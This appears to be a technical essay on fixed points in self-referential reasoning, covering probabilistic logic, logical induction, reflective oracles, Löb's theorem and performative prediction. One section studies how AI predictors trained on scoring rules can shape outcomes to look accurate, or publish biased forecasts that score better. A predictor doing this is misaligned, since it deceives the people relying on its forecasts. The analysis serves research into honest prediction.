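Logicians face a similar problem with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language therefore cannot contain its own truth predicate, an expression that applies to exactly its true sentences. One response is to define truth for each language in a richer language. Another is to treat sentences like the liar as neither true nor false, but this also leaves many non-paradoxical sentences without a truth value.

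Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. An excerpt from their work appears in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The forum post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the argument. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives 1 to tautologies and 0 to contradictions, and if

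P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

for all sentences φ and ψ. Ideally P would also have exact knowledge of itself. For any rational numbers a and b, P(φ) would lie strictly between a and b if and only if P gave probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

No coherent probability assignment P can have exact self-knowledge. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, exact self-knowledge requires P to assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". G is equivalent to that sentence, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". Exact self-knowledge requires this to be true, so P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

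Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction of the condition: if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. P therefore assigns probability 1 to arbitrarily close bounds on each of its own values, but not necessarily to the exact value.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If G is the sentence "I will act", this describes the agent from the start of the section. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G. If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 1 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be 1/2. This value causes no contradiction, because P assigns probability 1 only to the claim that P(G) is extremely close to 1/2, and probability 1/2 to the claim that it is slightly below.

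*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 announcement of the result, illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Someone who reasoned this way would think there was about a 30% chance that the probability they assigned to the sentence was slightly under 0.3, and about a 70% chance that it was slightly over. They would still be certain that it was under 0.30001.

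To show that such an assignment exists, the proof starts from any coherent assignment P′ that gives probability 1 to the axioms. It takes every true statement of the form "P′(φ) lies strictly between a and b" and rewrites it with the language's own symbol P in place of P′. Let F(P′) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms and to all of these rewritten statements. The assignments form a compact convex set and F meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so some assignment P′ belongs to F(P′). This assignment gives probability 1 to all of these statements about itself.

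Such an assignment cannot give probability 1 to the claim that it has this property in general, since that would lead to a contradiction. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents the stronger result that such an assignment cannot give any positive probability to its own coherence together with a version of the principle stated inside the language.

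*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a related limit on certainty. The paper shows that a minimal set of axioms becomes inconsistent when we add the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The inconsistency comes from a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is not 1. The approach of Christiano and his co-authors doesn't require this rule. If a sentence has probability 1, P must assign probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is above 0.999, but not necessarily to the claim that it is exactly 1.

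The symbol P still doesn't fully match the probabilities it represents. P(G) is in fact 1/2, so the statement "P(G) < 1/2" is false of the actual assignment, but P gives it probability 1/2. This mismatch may matter little in mathematics, but for an agent it raises the same difficulty as Demski's reading of continuity, because a machine that could read P(G) exactly would show that the agent does not act.

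### Prices that settle on sentences about themselves

The 2013 proof does not show how to compute the assignment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that handles similar sentences. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, treating each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of such prices is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can generate quickly makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

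For each day n, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Traders would buy a share in it if the price were clearly below 80 cents, since the share would pay $1, and sell if the price were clearly above, since the share would be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

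They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%. But that would make the claim false, so your probability should fall again. As 10am approaches, your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

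To set each day's prices, the algorithm combines many traders into one. Suppose for simplicity that only one sentence is on sale, and that at price v the combined trader buys T(v) shares, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm looks for a fixed point of the map that sends v to

v + T(v),

with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 replaced by 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only if the price is already $1 and sells only if it is already $0, so it cannot make a profit. If the trader buys 10(0.8 − v) shares, for example, the only fixed point is 0.8.

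Brouwer's theorem guarantees that T has a fixed point if T is continuous, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues restrict traders to continuous strategies. Without the restriction, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.8 and sell one otherwise. T would then send every price below 0.8 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price would be a fixed point.

The algorithm finds a close approximation to the fixed point by brute-force search, which is computable but, as the paper acknowledges, impractical. On day n the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements turn out to be true, so it can gain at most $1 over all days.

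A logical inductor also knows its own prices only approximately. It learns to be nearly certain whether a price lies in a given range if the price is inside or outside that range by a small margin. The margin can shrink over time, but the inductor is not guaranteed to reach near certainty about prices right at the edge.

This affects how far a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. Suppose a sentence says that the inductor will assign it a probability below 1/2 on some later day. If the inductor conditions on that later probability being exactly 1/2, it considers the sentence very unlikely. If it conditions only on the later probability being extremely close to 1/2, it gives the sentence a probability of about 1/2.

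### What a reflective oracle does

In many problems an agent also has to predict other agents that are predicting it. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they don't. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each knows the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Even if they could predict each other perfectly, whichever player was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be consistent.

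A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It doesn't solve the problem of self-prediction, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a device that can predict such programs.

Their programs can toss coins with any rational bias and can put questions to an oracle O. A question has the form O(M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may itself use O. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle. For programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must follow these rules:

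- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.
- If P(M = 1) = p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, or choose between them at random with any odds.

The oracle's answers are independent, even when a program repeats a query. A list of the probabilities of the answer 1 for every M and p therefore fully describes an oracle. By querying the oracle about the same M with different values of p, a program can find P(M = 1) to any desired precision.

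Now consider the program M that asks O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain, so M would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 for certain, so M would always output 1, also a contradiction. Therefore M must output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer 1 half the time.

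If the program uses a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The random answer makes a consistent oracle possible here, just as the vertical line makes a fixed point possible in Kakutani's theorem. Some other programs, such as the one that outputs O(M, 1/2) unchanged, have several consistent oracles.

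### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one program at a time, but a reflective oracle must satisfy its rules for every program at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Two lists of numbers between 0 and 1 describe a candidate oracle. The first list contains query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1 to O(M, p). The second contains eval(M), a proposed value for the probability that M outputs 1. These lists can be quite wrong at the start. The map F takes a pair of lists and returns every pair that meets two sets of conditions.

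The new query list must satisfy the oracle's rules, with eval(M) in place of P(M = 1). The new query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the old eval(M) equals p, the new query(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.

The new eval list comes from running each program for one step. If M has stopped, the new eval(M) is its output. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes program N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N). If M tosses a coin, the new value is the average of the old values for the two programs it might become, weighted by the coin's bias. If M asks the oracle a question that has probability q of the answer 1, then

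new eval(M) = (1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′),

where M becomes N after the answer 0 and N′ after the answer 1.

At a fixed point, both lists satisfy these conditions. Following a program M step by step shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and at most the probability that it doesn't output 0 within that many steps. If M is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, these bounds converge as the number of steps grows, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The query list is therefore a reflective oracle.

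It remains to check Kakutani's conditions. The possible pairs of lists form a compact convex set. Each condition on a new entry either fixes its value or leaves it free within an interval, so F always returns a non-empty, closed, convex set. F also has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of eval lists approaches a limit in which eval(M) is above p. From some point on, eval(M) is already above p, so the new query(M, p) is 1 from there on and also in the limit. The same reasoning works when the limit is below p. When the limit is exactly p, every answer is allowed, including the limit of the new query(M, p) values.

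Fallenstein and colleagues prove a slightly more general result: given any oracle and any set of questions, there is another oracle that follows the rules on those questions and answers all others with the same probabilities as the original. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a simpler version of the proof, in which the oracle must follow the rules on every question.

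### Oracles and Nash equilibria

A causal agent with two acts, 0 and 1, can use a reflective oracle to choose. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and write u(1) and u(0) for the utilities that result from the two acts. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability equal to the average of

[u(1) − u(0) + 1]/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better in expectation, so the agent can take the act that O(E, 1/2) returns. If the acts tie, the oracle may randomise, and so may the agent.

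In Death in Damascus, let act 1 be staying, and let Death predict the man by running the man's program separately. If the man stays with probability p, then after scaling the payoffs, E outputs 1 with probability 1 − 10p/11. If p is below 0.55, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle must make him stay for certain. If p is above 0.55, it is below 1/2, so the oracle must make him flee. Both cases contradict the assumed value of p, so the only consistent oracle makes him stay with probability 0.55, the fixed point found earlier. His beliefs about Death already include Death's predictions of him, and neither program runs forever.

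The same construction works for any number of agents. Suppose n players each have two acts, and player i has a program Eᵢ that compares them, treating the other players' programs as part of the world. Player i takes the act that O(Eᵢ, 1/2) returns. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities of choosing act 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to these n questions satisfy its rules.

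It follows that every reflective oracle makes the players play some equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium of the game is played under some reflective oracle. We can find this oracle by starting with one that gives the equilibrium probabilities on the n questions, then using the more general existence result to make it follow the rules on all other questions.

In Matching Pennies, let act 1 be heads. The first player's program E₁ then outputs 1 with the probability that the second player chooses heads, and E₂ outputs 1 with the probability that the first player chooses tails. If the second player chose heads more than half the time, the oracle would have to make the first player always choose heads and therefore the second player always choose tails, which is a contradiction. Every other case leads to a similar contradiction, except the one in which both players choose heads exactly half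 the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a foundation for game theory in which players are an ordinary part of the world, as programs that the environment contains. The usual description of a game has to list its players separately from everything else. The agents still evaluate their acts causally, so two of them in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect, as in the earlier example.

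Fallenstein and colleagues also construct oracles from Nash equilibria. They start with a finite set of questions whose programs ask only questions from that set, and no more than a fixed number of times. They then define a game whose equilibria give oracles that follow the rules on that set. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. The player's utility is p for choosing 0 and the probability that M outputs 1 for choosing 1.

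This probability may depend on the main player's own odds, but payoffs in a game can depend only on the acts that players choose. The construction therefore adds "copy" players and auxiliary players who play a version of Matching Pennies against them. In equilibrium, each copy has to use the same odds as its main player.

For the program that outputs the opposite of O(M, 1/2), this gives a game with three players. The main player gets a payoff of 1/2 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, its payoff is 1 when its copy chooses 0 and 0 otherwise. If both choose 1 with probability q, the main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − q. It would always choose 1 if q were below 1/2 and always choose 0 if q were above 1/2, so q must be 1/2.

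### Computing a fixed point and arriving at one

We can also compute the oracle's answers to such a finite set of questions by applying any method for finding Nash equilibria to this game. The proof for all questions together gives no such method, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it.

With two acts and a continuous response map f, an agent can approximate a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval of possible predictions. At each step it computes f(p) at the midpoint p, then keeps the upper half if f(p) is above p and the lower half if it is below. Twenty steps locate a fixed point to within a millionth. With more than two acts, there is no equally simple way to tell which part of the space to keep.

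Even if a fixed point is easy to compute, the agent may not reach it by revising its beliefs. For example, the agent that acts below 1/2 has a fixed point at 1/2 when the drop in its response map f is smoothed over the range from 0.49 to 0.51. If it starts at 0.499 and repeatedly adopts the probability f returns, it moves to 0.55, then to 0, then to 1, and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it moved only a hundredth of the way towards f(p) each time, it would go from 0.499 to 0.49951 and then steadily closer to 1/2.

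Several agents face the further problem of reaching the same fixed point. In the theorem about Nash equilibria, the players all consult one oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. The proof that such an oracle exists does not show how separate agents, each working out its own beliefs, would come to agree on the same one.

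## When there are several fixed points, and whether any is privileged

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee at least one fixed point but put no upper limit on the number. Death in Damascus has one, the 4-or-3 problem has three, and an actuator that copies the agent's belief makes every self-prediction a fixed point. An agent with several consistent self-predictions needs a reason to hold one of them, and the obvious candidates are the standards we already use to judge beliefs, such as accuracy.

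### Response maps with a single fixed point

A response map f is a contraction if there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two self-predictions p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L × |p − q|.

By Banach's theorem, a contraction f has exactly one fixed point. If p and q are both fixed points, the distance between them is at most L times itself, so it must be zero because L < 1. The agent can find the fixed point by starting anywhere and applying f repeatedly, because each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L.

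If the actuator jams with probability ε, its map f is a contraction with L = 1 − ε, so it has only one fixed point, 1/2. But when ε is 0.01, f must be applied about 69 times to halve the distance to that point.

A map can have a single fixed point without being a contraction. If there are two acts and f is continuous and never rises as p rises, its curve crosses the diagonal only once. The smoothed version of the agent that acts when p is below 1/2 has such an f. If p and q are both fixed points, with p < q, then f must rise by exactly q − p between them. So an agent with two acts has several fixed points only if, over some range, expecting an act makes it more likely.

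### Agents that act on proofs

The fixed point can also be unique for agents that reason by proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier work had looked for pairs of strategies whose outputs were consistent with each other, but often there were several such pairs or none. The programs in this paper instead search for proofs about their opponents in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

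Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection when FairBot plays a copy of itself, even though mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. By this theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If A is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes A true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so it also proves A, and both copies cooperate.

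The general result is the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, which D. de Jongh and G. Sambin proved independently in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states it for any formula A(p) in which p appears only inside a □, where □p means "p is provable". For each such formula, there is a formula B that doesn't contain p and is provably equivalent to A(B). Any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to B.

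For FairBot against itself, A(p) is □p, and B is a formula that is always true. If A(p) is "not □p", then B is the statement that arithmetic is consistent. The restriction on where p appears is essential, because if A(p) is just p, every formula is a fixed point. Similarly, every self-prediction is a fixed point when the actuator copies the agent's belief.

Because the solution depends only on the logical form of the rules, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But the rules determine which outcome is consistent. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that two copies of this program defect. Two FairBots therefore cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Their cooperation does not show that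 cooperation is generally the more reasonable prediction.

### One program with three consistent answers

A program that consults a reflective oracle can resemble FairBot and still have several fixed points. Let M be the program that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the answer:

M = O(M, 1/2).

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, which is also the probability that M outputs 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 for certain, so q is 1. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 for certain, so q is 0. If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, including 1/2. The consistent values are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, and the oracle's rules do not favour any of them.

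Ten different programs of this kind that don't refer to one another have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent combinations of answers. The general existence result of Fallenstein and colleagues implies that each combination belongs to some reflective oracle. There are infinitely many such programs, so a reflective oracle's answers about them can encode any information. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* likewise shows that any probability measure, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle.

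The same paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and will pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. One oracle might have everyone step left and another might have everyone step right. If each person consults a different one, they collide, even though both oracles are consistent. The paper leaves open whether reflective oracles are in any sense the unique or central solution to the problem of agents that must predict one another.

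### Fixed points that attract and fixed points that repel

Although several self-predictions may be consistent, an agent that revises its beliefs may only reach some of them. Near a fixed point p*, a smooth response map is almost a straight line with some slope s, so

f(p) − p* ≈ s × (p − p*).

Applying f multiplies the distance from p* by about s. If s is between −1 and 1, nearby self-predictions move closer and the fixed point is attracting. If s is above 1 or below −1, they move away and it is repelling. (With more than two acts, a matrix replaces the slope, and the fixed point is attracting if all the matrix's eigenvalues have size below 1.)

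Take the map

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1),

where x is the probability of acting. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope is 1/3 at 0 and at 1, so both attract. At 1/2 the curve is vertical, so 1/2 repels. An agent that starts at 0.6 moves to about 0.79, then 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99. One that starts at 0.4 moves towards 0 at the same rate.

If we replace the cube root with a cube, the fixed points are still 0, 1/2 and 1, but now 1/2 attracts and the other two repel. An agent that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.504. *FixDT* points out that which of a robot's beliefs are attracting depends on how its motor is wired to respond to them.

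Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the fixed points are less extreme. A newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing it. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. If the newspaper starts at 0.5 and keeps correcting its forecast to match what then happens, it ends up at 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, it ends up at 0.9. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, but the depositors would much prefer 0.1.

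In the 4-or-3 problem, a causal agent that starts just below 3/4 moves to 0 and one that starts just above moves to 1, so 3/4 repels while 0 and 1 attract. Because both 0 and 1 are stable, the agent can't use stability to decide whether to expect A, which earns 4, or B, which earns 3. *FixDT* warns that in other problems the attracting fixed points can be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

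Stability also depends on how the agent revises its beliefs. If f has slope s at a fixed point and the agent moves only a fraction h of the way towards f(p) each time, each step multiplies its distance from the fixed point by about 1 + h(s − 1). The smoothed agent from the previous section has a slope of −50 at 1/2, so it reaches 1/2 only by small steps. With h = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.49. If s is above 1, as it is at the bank's 0.6, the multiplier is above 1 for every h, so the fixed point repels however small the steps are.

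### Calibration, score and simplicity

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 75% happen 75% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An agent at a fixed point is calibrated by definition, so in the 4-or-3 problem calibration rules out 1/2 but does not distinguish between the three fixed points.

A stricter standard is the logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The smaller the loss, the better the forecast. At a fixed point p, the expected loss is

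−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

measured in units called nats. This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and about 0.56 at p = 3/4.

| Problem | Fixed point | Attracts or repels | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-or-3 problem | 0 | attracts | 0 |
| 4-or-3 problem | 3/4 | repels | 0.56 |
| 4-or-3 problem | 1 | attracts | 0 |
| Bank run | 0.1 | attracts | 0.33 |
| Bank run | 0.6 | repels | 0.67 |
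| Bank run | 0.9 | attracts | 0.33 |

The log loss is lower at fixed points where the outcome is easier to predict. An agent that always chooses A gets a lower loss than one that chooses A three times in four and knows it, but this is because its behaviour is less random, not because it knows itself better. The loss also doesn't depend on what the outcomes are worth, so certainty of A and certainty of B score equally well, as do a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run.

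Log loss is one of many proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others is never the best-scoring one. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore the one with the lowest or highest probability.

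Which of the two fixed points scores best depends on the scoring rule, even among strictly proper rules. Suppose we pay the newspaper by a strictly proper rule and add a fixed bonus whenever the bank has a run. The new rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. If the newspaper has no influence on the bank, the bonus gives it no reason to change its report. But if readers react to the forecast, a large enough bonus for a run makes 0.9 the best-scoring fixed point, and a large enough bonus for the bank's survival makes 0.1 the best.

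We might instead prefer the fixed point with the simplest description, as scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence. But the length of a description depends on the language. In ordinary notation, 0 and 1 look simpler than 3/4, but a language could have a single symbol for 3/4 and need a long expression for 1. The choice of language matters relatively little when descriptions are long, but the descriptions of a map's fixed points may differ in length by only a few symbols, and then changing the language can change which one is simplest. Even if we settle on a language, it is unclear why simplicity should count as evidence here. A simpler theory may be more likely to be true, but every fixed point is a self-prediction that would be true if the agent held it.

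### Whether training selects the best-scoring fixed point

A predictor trained to score well might end up at the best-scoring fixed point, even if a good score is no reason to think that point privileged. The forum post *predictors as agents* originally argued that it would. Its example is a system that learns to predict the images from a camera in a laboratory, where the staff read its predictions. Bob suspects that Alice is plotting against him. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The post claims that the system will output whichever prediction is easier to get right.

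A commenter objected that the simplest methods for finding a reflective oracle would not look for the best-scoring one. The post's author answered that training adjusts the whole model to reduce its loss, including whatever part of it searches for fixed points. The commenter then described a procedure that ends at a fixed point with a worse score. A program might ask a reflective oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.3. If the answer is 1, it outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and if the answer is 0, it outputs 0. If q is the probability that the oracle answers 1, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9q, and the consistent values of q are 0, 1/3 and 1.

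The procedure starts with q = 0.5, runs the program a million times, and moves q 1% of the way towards the answer that the results support. At first about 45% of the outputs are 1. This is above 0.3, so q rises to 0.505 and keeps rising until it is close to 1. The program then outputs 1 nine times in ten, with an expected log loss of about 0.33. The loss would have been 0 at q = 0, but the procedure would have reached that point only if it had started below 1/3.

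The author replied that reflective oracles are an odd case, because an oracle's answers are either right or wrong, so every consistent oracle scores the same. The author had in mind models that output probabilities, and expected these to favour fixed points that are easy to compute, but not ones with less random outcomes. Another commenter thought that which fixed points are favoured depends on the learning algorithm, because one that tries many random settings and keeps the best-scoring one would favour predictable fixed points, but one that improves its predictions by small local steps would not necessarily do so.

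The author later withdrew the argument in an update to the post. Suppose a model predicts outcome A 70% of the time and outcome B 30% of the time, and each prediction causes the outcome it predicts. A then makes up 70% of the data, so training does not shift the model towards B, even if B is easier to predict in detail. Training only makes the model better at predicting each outcome. The author now expects the model to end up with a mixture of fixed points, weighted towards those that are simpler for its learning method.

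Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the algorithm matters. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q. An algorithm that compares the scores of whole policies maximises S(p, f(p)), which includes the report's effect on the world. An algorithm that takes the results of its last report as given, and looks only for the p that would have fitted them best, maximises S(p, q) with q held fixed. If it converges, it converges to a fixed point, and which one depends on where it started.

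Rubi and Johannes draw a similar distinction for AI systems that only answer questions. A system that considers the effects of its answers might aim for the most predictable fixed point. A system that ignores these effects might still arrive at a fixed point, though not in pursuit of any goal. They also consider a system that replaces every reference to its own prediction with a fixed guess. This gives a unique answer, but usually an inaccurate one. In the bank example, a guess of 0.5 would give a forecast of 0.476, but publishing that forecast would lower the probability of a run to about 0.446.

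### Scores that reward reporting something else

An algorithm that maximises S(p, f(p)) may not choose a fixed point at all. Suppose that the probability of a bank run is

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p,

where p is again the published forecast. This map is a contraction and its only fixed point is 0.6. Suppose also that the newspaper's penalty is the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This is the Brier score, a strictly proper rule.

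If the newspaper forecasts 0.6, its expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If it forecasts 0.8, the probability of a run rises to 0.68 and the expected penalty is

0.68 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.232.

The newspaper does best by publishing a forecast of 0.8, even though that is off by 12 percentage points, because the forecast makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict.

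Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, some contraction has that number as its only fixed point but gives a different report a better score. They also prove that if a smooth response map is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being a fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability. Moving the report a small distance d from a fixed point makes it less accurate, which lowers the expected score by only about d². But the move also changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and this usually changes the expected score by an amount proportional to d, which is larger than d² effects when d is small.

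They also simulated predictions over five outcomes with the Brier score, using 948 randomly generated linear maps. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These are toy examples, but they suggest the errors can be large enough to matter.

With two outcomes and a known limit on how steeply f can change, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close as we like to a fixed point. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

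So rewarding a predictor for a good score is not enough to make it report fixed points. One alternative is to train it by the method that takes the results of the last report as given. Another is to use a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the price much, since its equilibrium prices are close to fixed points. A causal agent that believes its report has no effect on the probabilities it is trying to match also arrives at a fixed point, because no other report is ratifiable.

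### Whether the facts leave the belief open

The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* rejects the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that the facts can leave open what an agent should believe about its own action. It argues that my actions are as much a part of reality as the weather. "I will go to the beach this evening" is true or false depending on whether I go, just as "it will rain this evening" is true or false depending on whether it rains. In both cases we lack information now and will have it by tonight. Similarly, someone from the tropics who is flying to Murmansk may not yet know whether snow is white, but will find out on arrival.

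The post also denies that the belief about the beach is circular. Ordinarily, my decision to go explains my belief that I will go. The belief can also turn out false if a tsunami closes the beach, I catch a cold, or I don't feel like going by evening.

Evidence may not be enough to determine which self-prediction an agent should hold, even though the post is right that a self-prediction is true or false in the same way as any other prediction. If the chance of rain is 25% whatever I believe, the response map is flat at 0.25, its only fixed point is 0.25, and I can learn that this is the right number by studying the weather. In the 4-or-3 problem, the agent may know the payoffs, the forecaster and its own way of choosing, and still have three self-predictions, each of which would be correct if the agent held it. The missing fact is which one it will believe, and it can't look that up before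 forming the belief.

The tsunami and the cold change the map, but it may still have more than one fixed point. Suppose I go to the beach with probability 0.95 if I think I probably will, and 0.05 if I think I probably won't. Then I would be wrong to be certain that I will go, but 0.95 and 0.05 are both fixed points.

When a reader raised *FixDT* in the comments, the post's author replied that beliefs whose truth depends on the belief itself are a different matter and that the post makes no claims about them. The author added that the idea of a world that reacts to an agent's beliefs is confused in an important way, but left the explanation for another time. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. If a decision always comes first and the belief merely records it, the decision determines the belief. But an agent that needs a forecast of its own action to decide, like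 the causal agent in the 4-or-3 problem, cannot wait for the decision to determine the forecast.

Determinism doesn't remove the difficulty either. If the world is deterministic, the agent's starting belief and its method of revision already determine which fixed point it will reach, and an observer who knew both could work out which. But if the agent learned the observer's answer, this new evidence could change its belief. To remain correct, the answer would have to be a fixed point of this larger process, which might also have several.

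### What "none is privileged" means

In the 4-or-3 problem, an agent that knows the whole response map and cares only about accuracy has no reason to expect A rather than B. Predictability, stability and simplicity can each break some ties, but they depend respectively on the amount of chance in the outcome, the process of revision and the choice of language. No fixed point is privileged, in the sense that none of these criteria makes one consistent self-prediction truer than another.

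Even with several fixed points, an agent can be wrong about what it will do. In the 4-or-3 problem, for example, a self-prediction of 1/2 would be wrong because an agent that held it would certainly choose B. The agent also isn't equally likely to end up at each fixed point, and experience may teach it about some but not others (see "Learning from experience which fixed points are available").

The fixed points can also differ in value. In the baker's version of the problem, you would rather correctly expect fresh bread than correctly expect breakfast at home. Whether that preference can be a reason to expect the bread is a question for decision theory (see "Choosing among the fixed points").

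## Valuing actions the agent does not expect to take

To prefer one fixed point to another, an agent has to know what the acts it is not going to take would be worth. If you are certain that you will eat breakfast at home, conditional probability can't tell you how a walk to the bakery would turn out. The probability of a state S given an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

and when P(A) is zero this comes to 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The expected value of A is then undefined, and the agent can fill the gap with any number. If the number is low, the agent won't take A, so it will never discover that the number was wrong.

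In the 4-or-3 problem with a forecast that always matches the act, an evidential agent takes A at every p above 0, but at p = 0, A has no defined value. If the agent assigns A a value of 4 there, it takes A, so 0 is not a fixed point. If it assigns any value below 3, it takes B, so 0 is a fixed point.

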